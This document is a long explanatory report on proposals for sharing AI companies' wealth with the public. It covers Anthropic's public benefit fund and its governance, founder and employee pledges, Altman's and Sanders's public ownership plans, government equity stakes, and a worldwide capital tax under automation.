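Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares immediately, subject to stockholder approval. Its board could then add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline.

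Stockholders still had to approve the plan on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic has since issued the 846,840,960 shares, a figure Mint takes from the amended prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) also treats the contribution as complete. Stockholders therefore presumably approved the plan, though neither article describes a vote.

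The shares made up 5% of the company on 30 June, counting stock that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. They now make up slightly less, because Anthropic sold many new shares in the IPO. At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, they were worth about $74 billion. That would make the fund one of the world's largest charitable endowments, but it is only about $9 for each of the eight billion people on Earth.

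The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns, so it is unlikely to sue Anthropic for giving too little. By contrast, OpenAI's foundation is a separate nonprofit with its own legal duties, and the distributor under a Windfall Clause would be able to enforce its contract in court. Until Anthropic's fund gives something away, the 5% has only moved from one part of the company to another.

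Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start giving. Unlike an LLC, an American private foundation normally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, which would be around $3.7 billion for a fund of this size.

### How far the fund could grow

Anthropic's formula for adding shares can be read in two ways, with very different results. The baseline is the IPO price of $83, according to TechCrunch reporting that Canelakes cites. Shares could therefore first be added at $124.50, which is 50% higher.

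If the rises compound, the next threshold is 50% above $124.50, or $186.75, and each later one is 50% above the one before. If Anthropic always counts from the baseline, the thresholds are $41.50 apart, so the next is $166. The table shows the fund's largest possible stake under each reading, ignoring later sales of shares and anything the fund gives away.

| Share price compared with the baseline | Additions if rises compound | Fund's stake | Additions if counted from the baseline | Fund's stake |
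|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 7% | 2 | 9% |
| 5 times | 3 | 11% | 8 | 21% |
| 10 times | 5 | 15% | 18 | 41% |
| 20 times | 7 | 19% | 38 | 81% |

If the share price reaches ten times the baseline, the fund's maximum stake depends on how the 50% rises are counted. If each rise compounds on the last, five rises bring the price to 7.6 times the baseline and a sixth would need 11.4 times, so the fund could hold up to 15%. If each rise is 50% of the baseline, a tenfold price contains eighteen of them, and the fund could hold up to 41%. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, so tenfold growth would make it worth about $15 trillion. The fund would then have up to $2.25 trillion if the rises compound, or $6.15 trillion if they are counted from the baseline.

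The prospectus appears to support compounding. Mint describes its terms as an option for the board to add up to 2% "with each successive 50% rise in share price". Anthropic's announcement can be read either way, and UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* describes rises "compared with the IPO price", which sounds more like counting from the baseline. These are journalists' paraphrases, so the word "successive" is not conclusive. But if rises are counted from the baseline, the fund's stake would pass 100% once the share price reached about 25 times the baseline, and a company preparing to sell shares is unlikely to have offered investors those terms.

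The 15% figure is a maximum, because the board may add less than 2% at any step, or nothing. If it never added anything, the fund would still hold roughly 5% of a $15 trillion company, or $750 billion.

One advantage of the formula is that Anthropic's board could enlarge the fund as soon as the share price reached $124.50, whereas OpenAI's foundation has to wait 15 years to learn whether its warrant takes effect. The additions would also be easy for other shareholders to bear. If the company became ten times as valuable and the fund's stake rose from 5% to 15%, the other shareholders' stake would fall from 95% to 85% but be worth about nine times as much as before.

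### Pledges by employees and founders

*Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (Sultan and Shah) reports that roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares would serve public purposes once earlier pledges are included. Most of that 20% is outside the fund.

Anthropic matches shares that its employees give to charity. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part, and that the company gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving employees and one for each share donated by newer staff. The lower rate applies to people whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and Anthropic would have to add about $53 billion to match it.

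The matching plan is firmer than anything the fund has promised so far. Under its terms, Anthropic "will donate" matching shares, and it has set aside more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September, UA.News reports. After employees gave away shares in August, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense and in October handed over about 28 million matching shares, according to Protos. But the company owes a match only when an employee donates, and some employees may not carry out their pledges.

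Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own stock. Their holdings, listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, total about 1.7 billion shares, twice as many as the fund has. Sataua (2026) based the estimate in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* on the last private share price. Four weeks later, the Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion using the IPO price, although the founders had promised nothing more.

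They have not bound themselves to give any of it. Canelakes reports that Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They also can't yet sell or give away most of their shares, which are under a lock-up (an agreement by existing owners not to dispose of their stock) for up to a year after the IPO.

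The table below values each commitment at the IPO price of $83. The two employee figures adjust TechCrunch's estimates to that price.

| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | What makes it happen |
|---|---|---|
| First 5% for the fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has issued the shares, but it decides when the fund gives anything away |
| Further 2% additions | Nothing until $124.50 a share | The board may choose to make them |
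| Employees' gifts | About $20 billion | Each employee has to carry out the pledge |
| Company matching | About $46 billion | Anthropic owes it once an employee donates |
| Founders' 80% pledges | $112 billion | Each founder can withdraw |

The founders' pledges are therefore the largest and least certain item. They cover about 8% of the company's shares, a large part of the 20% that Anthropic describes as committed to public benefit. Canelakes notes that TechCrunch left out these pledges when it estimated that Anthropic's IPO could bring $156 billion to charity. That estimate assumed a share price of $95, and four days later the same shares were worth about $144 billion.

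Money can also reach a charitable account long before it reaches anyone in need. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants over time. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately, but the law sets no deadline for spending the money. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that nonprofits are already preparing to expand, which could hurt them if the share price falls or the gifts come slowly.

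### Who decides

Anthropic's board will decide on each addition to the fund, and ordinary shareholders have little say over who sits on the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains the rules in the final prospectus. The co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Owners of ordinary voting shares, including those who bought in the IPO, hold the other 49.9%. This general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the co-founders can choose all three if they agree.

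The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to protect its public purpose, chooses the other four directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the IPO, describes the trustees as independent people with no financial interest in the company. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Trustees choose new members and can renew each other's one-year terms without limit.

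thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long critical reading of the October filing, doubts that the trust is much of a check. He concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold their special share, and that they can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also considers the trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The trustees do have real power, since they elect most of the board. But nobody outside the company elects the trustees, and the people whom the fund is supposed to help have no vote at any stage.

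Each founder can also sell or donate up to 98% of the stock they held at the IPO before losing their vote over the special share, according to Mint. This makes the 80% pledges easier to keep, because the founders can fulfill them without giving up power. It also means that the same seven people will have most of the general votes even if they keep every pledge. Like the Windfall Clause, the pledges distribute money without changing who makes decisions about the AI.

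### The case against the fund and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic asked for credit for the fund before explaining how it would work. When it announced the plan, it had not disclosed the baseline, and EconoTimes pointed out that it had not named the people who would oversee the fund or receive its support. A month later, after the IPO, the company was still promising to publish more about governance in the coming months. When investors bought shares, neither they nor the public, in whose name Anthropic set up the fund, knew how it would choose its grants.

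The fund's purposes are also broad. Anthropic mentions large donations to established nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", and suggests that the fund might help workers who lose income because of AI. Paying every displaced worker in America would require eligibility rules, while awarding research grants requires expert judgement. Anthropic could choose either, or fund something that also helps its business, such as training for people who use its products.

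The one clear restriction is that Anthropic will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. This restriction applies only to the fund. Canelakes notes that Anthropic separately gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Anthropic chose an LLC mainly for flexibility. A tax-exempt charity has to follow rules about whom it may support and how, which could make it awkward to send money directly to a large group of people. Anthropic argues that AI is advancing quickly and could disrupt many workers' lives, so the fund may need to take bolder approaches than those funded by the $200 million the company had already committed to studying and addressing the problem. Anthropic says it keeps work with both public and commercial value, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, inside the company and reserves the fund for giving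 that has no business case.

The argument for flexibility is reasonable, since nobody knows what help people will need in ten years. But a fund can keep its purposes flexible and still have firm rules about who runs it and how much it gives each year. Anthropic could set such rules within an LLC, for example by appointing outside managers and requiring the fund to spend 5% of its value annually, while leaving the managers free to choose between grants and cash payments.

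Anthropic defends insider control by arguing that outside shareholders might push the company to put profit ahead of safety. In the filing, it calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a buyer to replace the whole board quickly. This could protect the fund from investors who would rather keep the shares, but not from directors who lose interest in it.

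The wider legal duty is also weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI, but the law does not specify how much its directors must give. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to the public purpose, so someone who lost a job to Claude and owned no Anthropic stock could not sue.

Paying the fund in shares also lets Anthropic keep cash that it needs. Zinner reports that the company has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and that about $70.7 billion of this falls due within twelve months of 30 September. Other shareholders each now own a slightly smaller part of the company. The fund can gain a great deal if Anthropic succeeds, but it owns part of only one company. If a rival captured most of the income from AI, the fund could shrink when people needed it most.

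### Elon Musk's promise to American children

In October 2026 Elon Musk promised American children shares in SpaceX, his rocket company, which also sells computing capacity to Anthropic. This is closer to universal basic capital than to a charitable fund, because the children would own the shares themselves and no board would have to choose which causes to fund.

If Anthropic's fund gave all 846.8 million of its shares to the roughly 73 million children in the United States, each child would receive about 11 or 12 shares, worth around $1,000 at the 23 November price. If the company later became ten times as valuable, those shares would be worth about $10,000. That would help someone starting adult life, but it would not come close to replacing wages.

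Direct ownership would address some criticisms of Anthropic's fund. Once a child owned a share, the company could not quietly change the share's purpose or delay spending it. The child would also receive any dividends and could eventually sell. But equal grants, like equal payments from a Windfall Trust, would give no more to children in greater need. People who sold early would miss later growth, and wealthy investors might end up with the shares. A gift to American children also would not help children elsewhere, whereas Anthropic's fund could support people in any country if its managers chose to.

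## Proposals for the public to own part of AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much stock to set aside and who would look after it. A government could instead hold shares in AI companies for its citizens through a sovereign wealth fund, and either pay the returns to everyone or spend them on public services. Sam Altman, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump have each supported some form of this for the United States. They disagree about how much the public should own and whether companies should be free to opt out.

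### How Alaska and Norway share oil money

Alaska created its Permanent Fund in 1976, shortly before oil began to flow from its northern fields, and must put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into it. The fund held more than $89 billion in 2026, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders's bill to create a similar fund for AI. Since 1982, the fund has paid an equal yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. Most other American states with such funds use them to pay for schools instead, as The Fulcrum notes.

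Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. It fell by about two thirds over those years, though the fund's value did not, because lawmakers set the dividend in the state budget, where a larger dividend leaves less for schools and roads. The state now takes out about 5% of the fund's average value each year, which would be around $4.5 billion at the fund's present size. A $1,000 dividend for some 740,000 residents costs at most $740 million, so most of the money pays for state services.

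Norway's oil fund, which belongs to the country's 5.6 million people, was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year, which is the return it expects after inflation. The money goes into the state budget rather than directly to citizens. That comes to roughly $60 billion a year, or nearly $11,000 per Norwegian, which people receive as hospitals, pensions and other services. The fund buys only foreign assets and may not own more than 10% of any listed company, so it mostly owns shares in firms that other governments regulate.

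Both governments already had a legal claim to the oil when companies began to extract it. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a government that wants a stake has to buy the shares, tax them away or persuade the owners to give them up. Sanders argues that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that hundreds of millions of people produced. This is a reasonable argument for some payment, but it doesn't establish how much. A model also depends on chips, electricity and engineers, which its developer paid for.

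### Altman's tax on companies and land

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Every company above a certain value would give the fund 2.5% of its stock each year, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of the land's value in cash. The fund would distribute all the stock and cash to citizens over 18, who could spend the money as they liked.

Altman started with about $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of private land, assumed that both would double in value in ten years, and subtracted 15% because the tax itself would lower their value. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults (Altman gave roughly $13,500). About $8,500 of this would arrive as shares and the rest as cash. The figure is somewhat too high because he included smaller companies, which would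 not pay the tax.

Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad. He also wanted citizens to gain when companies did. At his proposed rate, a company would issue new stock worth 2.5% of its value every year, so its original owners would own only about half of it after 27 years. Altman acknowledged that companies might respond by paying money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. He suggested a constitutional amendment to stop voters from continually raising the rate, and would have delayed the full 2.5% until the economy had grown by 50%.

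He offered the plan to start a conversation, and no bill in Congress appears to have adopted it. Five years later his company returned to the subject in less detail. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first published in April, calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". One is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund would get its money, as The Decoder pointed out. It also suggests higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and on lasting profits from AI.

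By 9 June OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000. The paper has led to a research programme, but no fund has been set up. Unlike the paper, Altman's 2021 essay named a tax rate, which OpenAI would have had to pay.

### Sanders's bill to take half

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or large AI models. A model counts as large if its developer used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it.

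Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own 50% of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The government would also receive half of each class of stock. At Anthropic, this would presumably include a share equivalent to the co-founders' special voting share.

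Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also requires a company to give the fund one more share for every share it later sells to investors or gives to staff as compensation. Otherwise the public's half would shrink as the company raised money. Google, Meta and other companies with large businesses outside AI would have to split off those businesses within 90 days, which is very little time for companies of that size.

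A seven-member commission would manage the shares, vote them and choose as many directors as the government's stake allowed. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate majorities, and no more than four could come from one party. Members could not own AI stock, could not have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, and could not join one for five years after leaving the commission. They would have to publish their votes. The directors they chose could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

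*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill's text does not guarantee these payments. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, but Congress would have to vote for the money and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cheques. The fund also could not be forced to sell shares to make the payments.

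Unless it sold shares, the fund would depend on company dividends for cash. A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. Since private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. Many AI companies pay no dividend because they spend what they earn and can raise on computing power. The commission could sell some stock, but this would reduce the public's control. The $1,000 payment is therefore possible in principle, but probably not in the first years.

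Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Trump's stakes and Altman's offer of 5%

Trump has shown more interest in public ownership than most Republican presidents. On 5 June 2026 he said the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). He was still promoting the idea later that month (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026).

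His administration had already been buying shares in other companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, days after Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign. By December 2026 the government owned part of 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. None of the leading model developers appears to be among them. Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. About a week later, the news site Semafor reported that he was considering one anyway.

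Altman had been discussing a government stake in OpenAI with the administration since early 2025. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that he had suggested that OpenAI and other leading American developers each give up 5%. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) names Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants and says it was unclear whether they would agree. OpenAI's share would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI and the administration have not announced a deal.

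Anthropic's position is less clear. Sanders's bill lists the company as a supporter of sovereign wealth funds because it had earlier raised the idea, but Tech Times reported that it did not join the June talks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasized taxation more in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that a progressive tax could be general or aimed at AI companies. When Anthropic announced in October that it planned to create its own fund, Elon Musk said it should give the shares directly to the public, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

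### What each American would receive

A fund can last indefinitely if it pays out no more than it earns after inflation. Norway assumes 3%, while Alaska and Sanders's bill use 5%. The table assumes a 4% payout, split equally among 342 million Americans. The middle row applies Altman's 5% to every company covered by Sanders's bill. Together, these companies would be worth about $14 trillion if a half stake in them is worth $7 trillion.

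| Public stake | Value of the stake | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $5 |
| 5% of all companies in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $82 |
| 50% of all companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $819 |

The first payment would be worth about the price of a sandwich, at most. Musk's promise of one SpaceX share for every American child is worth more, since a share cost $146 when he made it, but each child would get only one unless he repeats the offer. Sanders's fund would pay a family of four about $3,300 a year. Many families would notice that money, but it would not let anyone stop working.

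To replace a wage, the payment would have to be far larger. The median full-time American worker earns roughly $60,000 a year. Paying that to everyone would cost $20.5 trillion a year, about two thirds of America's present GDP. At a 4% payout, the fund would need $513 trillion. The companies in Sanders's proposal would have to become 73 times as valuable, making their combined value almost nine times the world's 2025 GDP. If the public owned only 5% of OpenAI, the company's value would have to rise about 12,000-fold.

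A lower target of $15,000 per person, or $60,000 for a family of four, would require the companies in Sanders's proposal to become about 18 times as valuable. That would take about 18 years if their value grew at 18% a year, the rate at which the whole economy grows in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations. Reaching $60,000 per person would take about 26 years at the same rate. Both are possible under full automation, but in that simulation wages collapse before automation is complete, so people could spend many years with falling wages and a dividend too small to live on.

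Altman argued in 2021 that technology would make goods much cheaper, so a modest payment would buy more than it does now. This could be true of clothes or medical advice, but it is less convincing for housing because land would stay scarce. Altman recognised this problem and proposed taxing land. His plan would also have paid much more than the later proposals because it covered most of the economy instead of a few companies.

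### Whether Congress could take the shares

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. The companies would probably argue that forcing them to hand over half their stock is such a taking. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers when it required them to give up part of their crop. Shares that carry votes and board seats are also valuable property, so the same reasoning could apply to them.

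Sanders's bill avoids the word "take" and describes the payment as an excise, a tax on an activity. Courts give Congress wide freedom to tax. The bill also requires newly issued shares, so the government would not remove any stock from an investor's account. Both points help the bill legally, but a judge could still see the payment as a tax on property, because the amount due depends on how much stock the company has and not on how much AI business it does. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a tax on property among the states by population, which would be nearly unworkable here because wealthy shareholders are concentrated in a few states.

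The government could avoid this dispute by paying for the shares, but $7 trillion is about its total annual spending. It could also accept the shares as a gift, as Altman suggested. A gift raises fewer constitutional questions, though OpenAI's other investors might object to losing 5% of their stake, and a company under pressure from Washington may not feel free to refuse. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that analysts consider the legal authority untested even for many of the stakes the government has already bought, and Congress did not approve the deals.

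### A regulator that owns the companies it regulates

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares in companies to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Officials might favour those companies over their competitors when they award contracts or enforce rules. They might also regulate the whole industry too lightly. If the public owned $7 trillion of AI stock, a safety rule that lowered share prices by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion, and voters who expected a dividend might blame whoever wrote the rule.

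In June 2026, Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models to comply with a government order on exports. Officials let it restore access after it had dealt with their safety concerns. If the government had owned 5% of Anthropic, its own order could have reduced the value of its investment. If it had also owned 5% of OpenAI, it might have gained from customers who switched to OpenAI. Officials might have acted in the same way, but companies and voters would have had good reason to wonder whether these investments had influenced the decision.

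The companies could benefit from the conflict. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Giving the government a five percent stake would be a good deal for them if it made the government reluctant to restrict them or keen to rescue them. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from bailing out a failing AI company, but Congress could still do so with other money.

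Supporters of Sanders's plan want the government on company boards because they think private owners have stronger reasons to ignore safety. The public would own half of each company and could block dangerous decisions that an ordinary regulator might learn of too late. The commission would have a duty to promote public safety, and its members could not profit personally. These rules would reduce bribery and favouritism, but not the pressure to keep the dividend high. The commission would also be responsible for protecting workers, competition, the environment and the fund's finances, and the bill sets no order of priority for when all these duties conflict.

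Non-voting shares would keep politicians out of company decisions, but the government would still earn more when the companies did. Norway limits this conflict of interest by investing abroad. The United States can hardly do that with AI, because most of the leading companies are American. It would be more practical to have separate bodies manage the fund and regulate safety, and to spread the fund's money across many industries so that no AI rule could greatly reduce the dividend.

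### Falling share prices and weaker investment

The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel stake, which rose to $61 billion in 2026 and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. The stake was still worth far more than the government had paid, but if a fund had been paying Americans 4% of its value each year, a fall like that would have cut those payments by about a third. Fortune (2026) asks what would happen if AI companies turned out not to be profitable. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses, since taxpayers would have paid nothing for the stock. The government wouldn't lose money it had spent on the stock, but families who relied on the payments would lose income.

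One way to soften these falls is to base payments on average share prices over several years. Alaska uses a five-year average, but Sanders's bill averages only the months of a single year, so a long slump would soon reduce people's payments.

A better defence of AI stock is that it could act as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares may fall, but most people will probably still have jobs. If AI replaces workers, the companies that own it could become far more valuable just as wages collapse, so the dividend would be largest when people needed it most. This works only if the profits go to companies the fund holds shares in.

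Critics of the bill say it would also reduce those profits. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, warn that such policies could discourage investment and slow innovation. They say this would matter more for AI because so many other industries use it. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, predicts that government directors would deprive consumers of new products. Other critics told The Center Square that companies would move abroad.

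A tax on existing stock cannot undo investments companies have already made. The matching rule for new shares is a bigger problem. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of new stock to build a data centre. It must also give the fund $10 billion of stock for free, so its existing private owners benefit only if the data centre adds more than $20 billion to the company's value. They would reject many worthwhile projects, or borrow the money instead. Congress could fix this by letting the fund's percentage shrink when a company raises money, as OpenAI's foundation accepts for its own stake.

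The $200 million threshold would also give companies a reason to keep their AI revenue just below it. A company with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of itself. If investors valued such companies at ten times revenue, the extra $2 million in sales would cost the owners about $1 billion. Altman's 2.5% a year would take much less from a company that had just crossed the threshold. Sanders's bill would treat a company that moved abroad as American if it was still run from the United States and did substantial business there, or if its old shareholders still owned most of it. This would stop a company from escaping by changing its address, but a founder could still start a new company abroad.

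### Companies that the fund would not own

Altman's offer of 5% covers only the leading developers. If competition makes their models cheap, the gains will go to chip makers, businesses that use AI and owners of scarce land, and the public's stake could be worth little. Sanders's bill also covers data centres, robot makers and companies that sell AI chips. But it would not cover a bank that replaced its staff with AI, or a landlord who charged a data centre more for its site. Some important suppliers, such as the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, are foreign, and Congress would find it hard to make them hand over half their stock.

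The public would get a more reliable share of the income from AI by owning a small part of every company. Altman's 2021 plan came close to this, since it would have taxed all large companies and land, and OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund would also invest in the wider economy. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, would concentrate ownership in the companies he expects to dominate the industry. This would give the public more control over how those companies develop AI but less reliable income. A general tax on capital could collect income from the rest of the economy.

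### People outside the United States

According to the findings in Sanders's bill, AI is built on the knowledge of humanity and its wealth must benefit humanity, but the payments would go only to people in the United States. If the same 5% of $7 trillion were split equally among all eight billion people, each would receive about $44 a year. That is little to an American, but it would matter to people who live on two or three dollars a day.

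The argument from training data also applies to people outside the United States, since Kenyan journalists and Brazilian programmers wrote some of that data too. American supporters can fairly reply that Congress answers to American voters and that a bill to send most of the money abroad would have no chance of passing, but that explains the politics without answering the argument. Other countries could tax AI companies' local sales, or buy listed shares as Norway does, though Norway can afford this because it sold oil for decades. The countries most likely to be left out have the least money to buy a stake, and their governments would be competing with much richer investors for shares whose price already reflects the hope of enormous profits.

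## A worldwide tax on capital

A general tax on capital could reach income that a fund of AI shares would miss. In December 2025 Trammell and Patel argued that once machines replace workers, little besides such a tax could stop inequality from growing without limit. They want the tax to be worldwide and progressive, with higher rates on larger fortunes. Piketty proposed a tax with both features in 2013. Trammell and Patel assume that people keep control of the machines.

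### How a few fortunes could absorb nearly everything

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It equals half the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by the average amount. If a tenth of the population shared everything equally and the rest had nothing, the coefficient would be 0.9.

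Trammell and Patel put the coefficient in the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. Wages are the main reason income is so much more equal than wealth. If wages became negligible and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

Inequality would probably rise further, because the poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help anyone build robots. Land might become much more valuable, but it is usually a small part of a house's price. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

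Company shares should gain much more from automation. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded stock, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. That gives a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.9, and Trammell and Patel think the true figure is much higher because ownership within the top 1% is also very unequal. Even fewer people own shares in private startups, which might grow fastest.

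They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could therefore settle at around 0.95, the same as if 5% of people shared all income equally and everyone else had none. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Their estimate assumes that everyone saves the same fraction of their income, earns the same return, pays the same tax rate and suffers no sudden losses.

Rich people tend to save more and earn more on what they save. Piketty found that larger American university endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010, and that the largest earned unusually high returns. He thought this was because large investors can hire better managers and buy into deals unavailable to small investors. Such deals are becoming more important. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, partly because outsiders find it hard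 to value a firm whose main asset is secret technology.

Suppose two families have no wages. One starts with $10 million, earns a 12% return each year and spends a sixth of it, so its fortune grows by 10% a year. The other starts with $1 million, earns 8% and spends half, so its fortune grows by 4% a year.

| Years | Richer family | Poorer family | Richer family's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
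| 0 | $10 million | $1 million | 91% |
| 25 | $108 million | $2.7 million | 97.6% |
| 50 | $1.2 billion | $7.1 million | 99.4% |
| 100 | $138 billion | $51 million | 99.96% |

The poorer family becomes fifty times as rich and still ends up with almost none of the total. In the past, falling returns and rising wages limited this widening of the gap, but they would no longer do so if machines did not need workers.

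Attitudes to risk also matter, because cautious investors fall behind and reckless ones eventually lose everything. A formula called the Kelly rule gives the amount of risk that makes a fortune grow fastest in the long run. Trammell and Patel argue that, given enough time, nearly everything would belong to those who started out richest, saved the most and invested roughly according to the rule.

### Why the rate would have to rise with wealth

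A flat tax on capital would not by itself stop the ratio between the two families' wealth from growing. If both paid 3% of their wealth each year, both fortunes would grow more slowly, but the ratio would rise just as fast. To keep it at ten to one, the government would have to tax only the richer family, at about 5.5% a year, or $600,000 out of $11 million in the first year.

Trammell and Patel particularly favor taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is wealth they would have spent if they had lived longer, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than a yearly tax on living people's wealth would. They also suggest letting banks invest small savers' deposits more freely, encouraging fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public, and requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth. The first two would raise small investors' returns but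 might not close the gap. A spending minimum is in effect a 100% tax on saving above a certain level, and it would be hard to enforce because almost any investment can be described as spending.

Heavy taxes on capital might become easier to defend once machines do the work. A government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage effort, and many people already consider an inherited fortune less fair than a high salary.

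### How quickly capital could leave

If only one country taxed capital heavily, it would lose much of its capital. Owners can invest new money abroad and let their existing factories wear out, though they rarely move the factories themselves. How long this loss takes depends on how fast capital grows.

Suppose an investor has $100 million in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax on capital. The investor leaves the existing capital where it is but puts all new earnings from both countries into the country with the lower tax. If capital earns 5% a year, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes about seven months.

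Leaving is even easier when equipment loses its value quickly. AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, according to research that Trammell and Patel cite. If the investor replaced worn-out equipment only in the low-tax country, then after one year, even at a 5% return, $70 million would be in the high-tax country and $140 million in the low-tax one.

Workers also tie capital to particular places today, since a factory needs people who know how to run it. Owners of fully automated factories could build them almost anywhere with energy and materials. They might even choose the open ocean or outer space, where no country has clear authority to tax them.

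Large countries can now pressure tax havens because most havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to abandon its bank secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report American account holders. In an automated economy, a haven that attracted most of the world's new machines could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and might even become a military threat to them. Trammell and Patel therefore expect a worldwide agreement to become both more necessary and more difficult. They hope AI could detect cheating and make threats of punishment more credible, but they call this hope tenuous.

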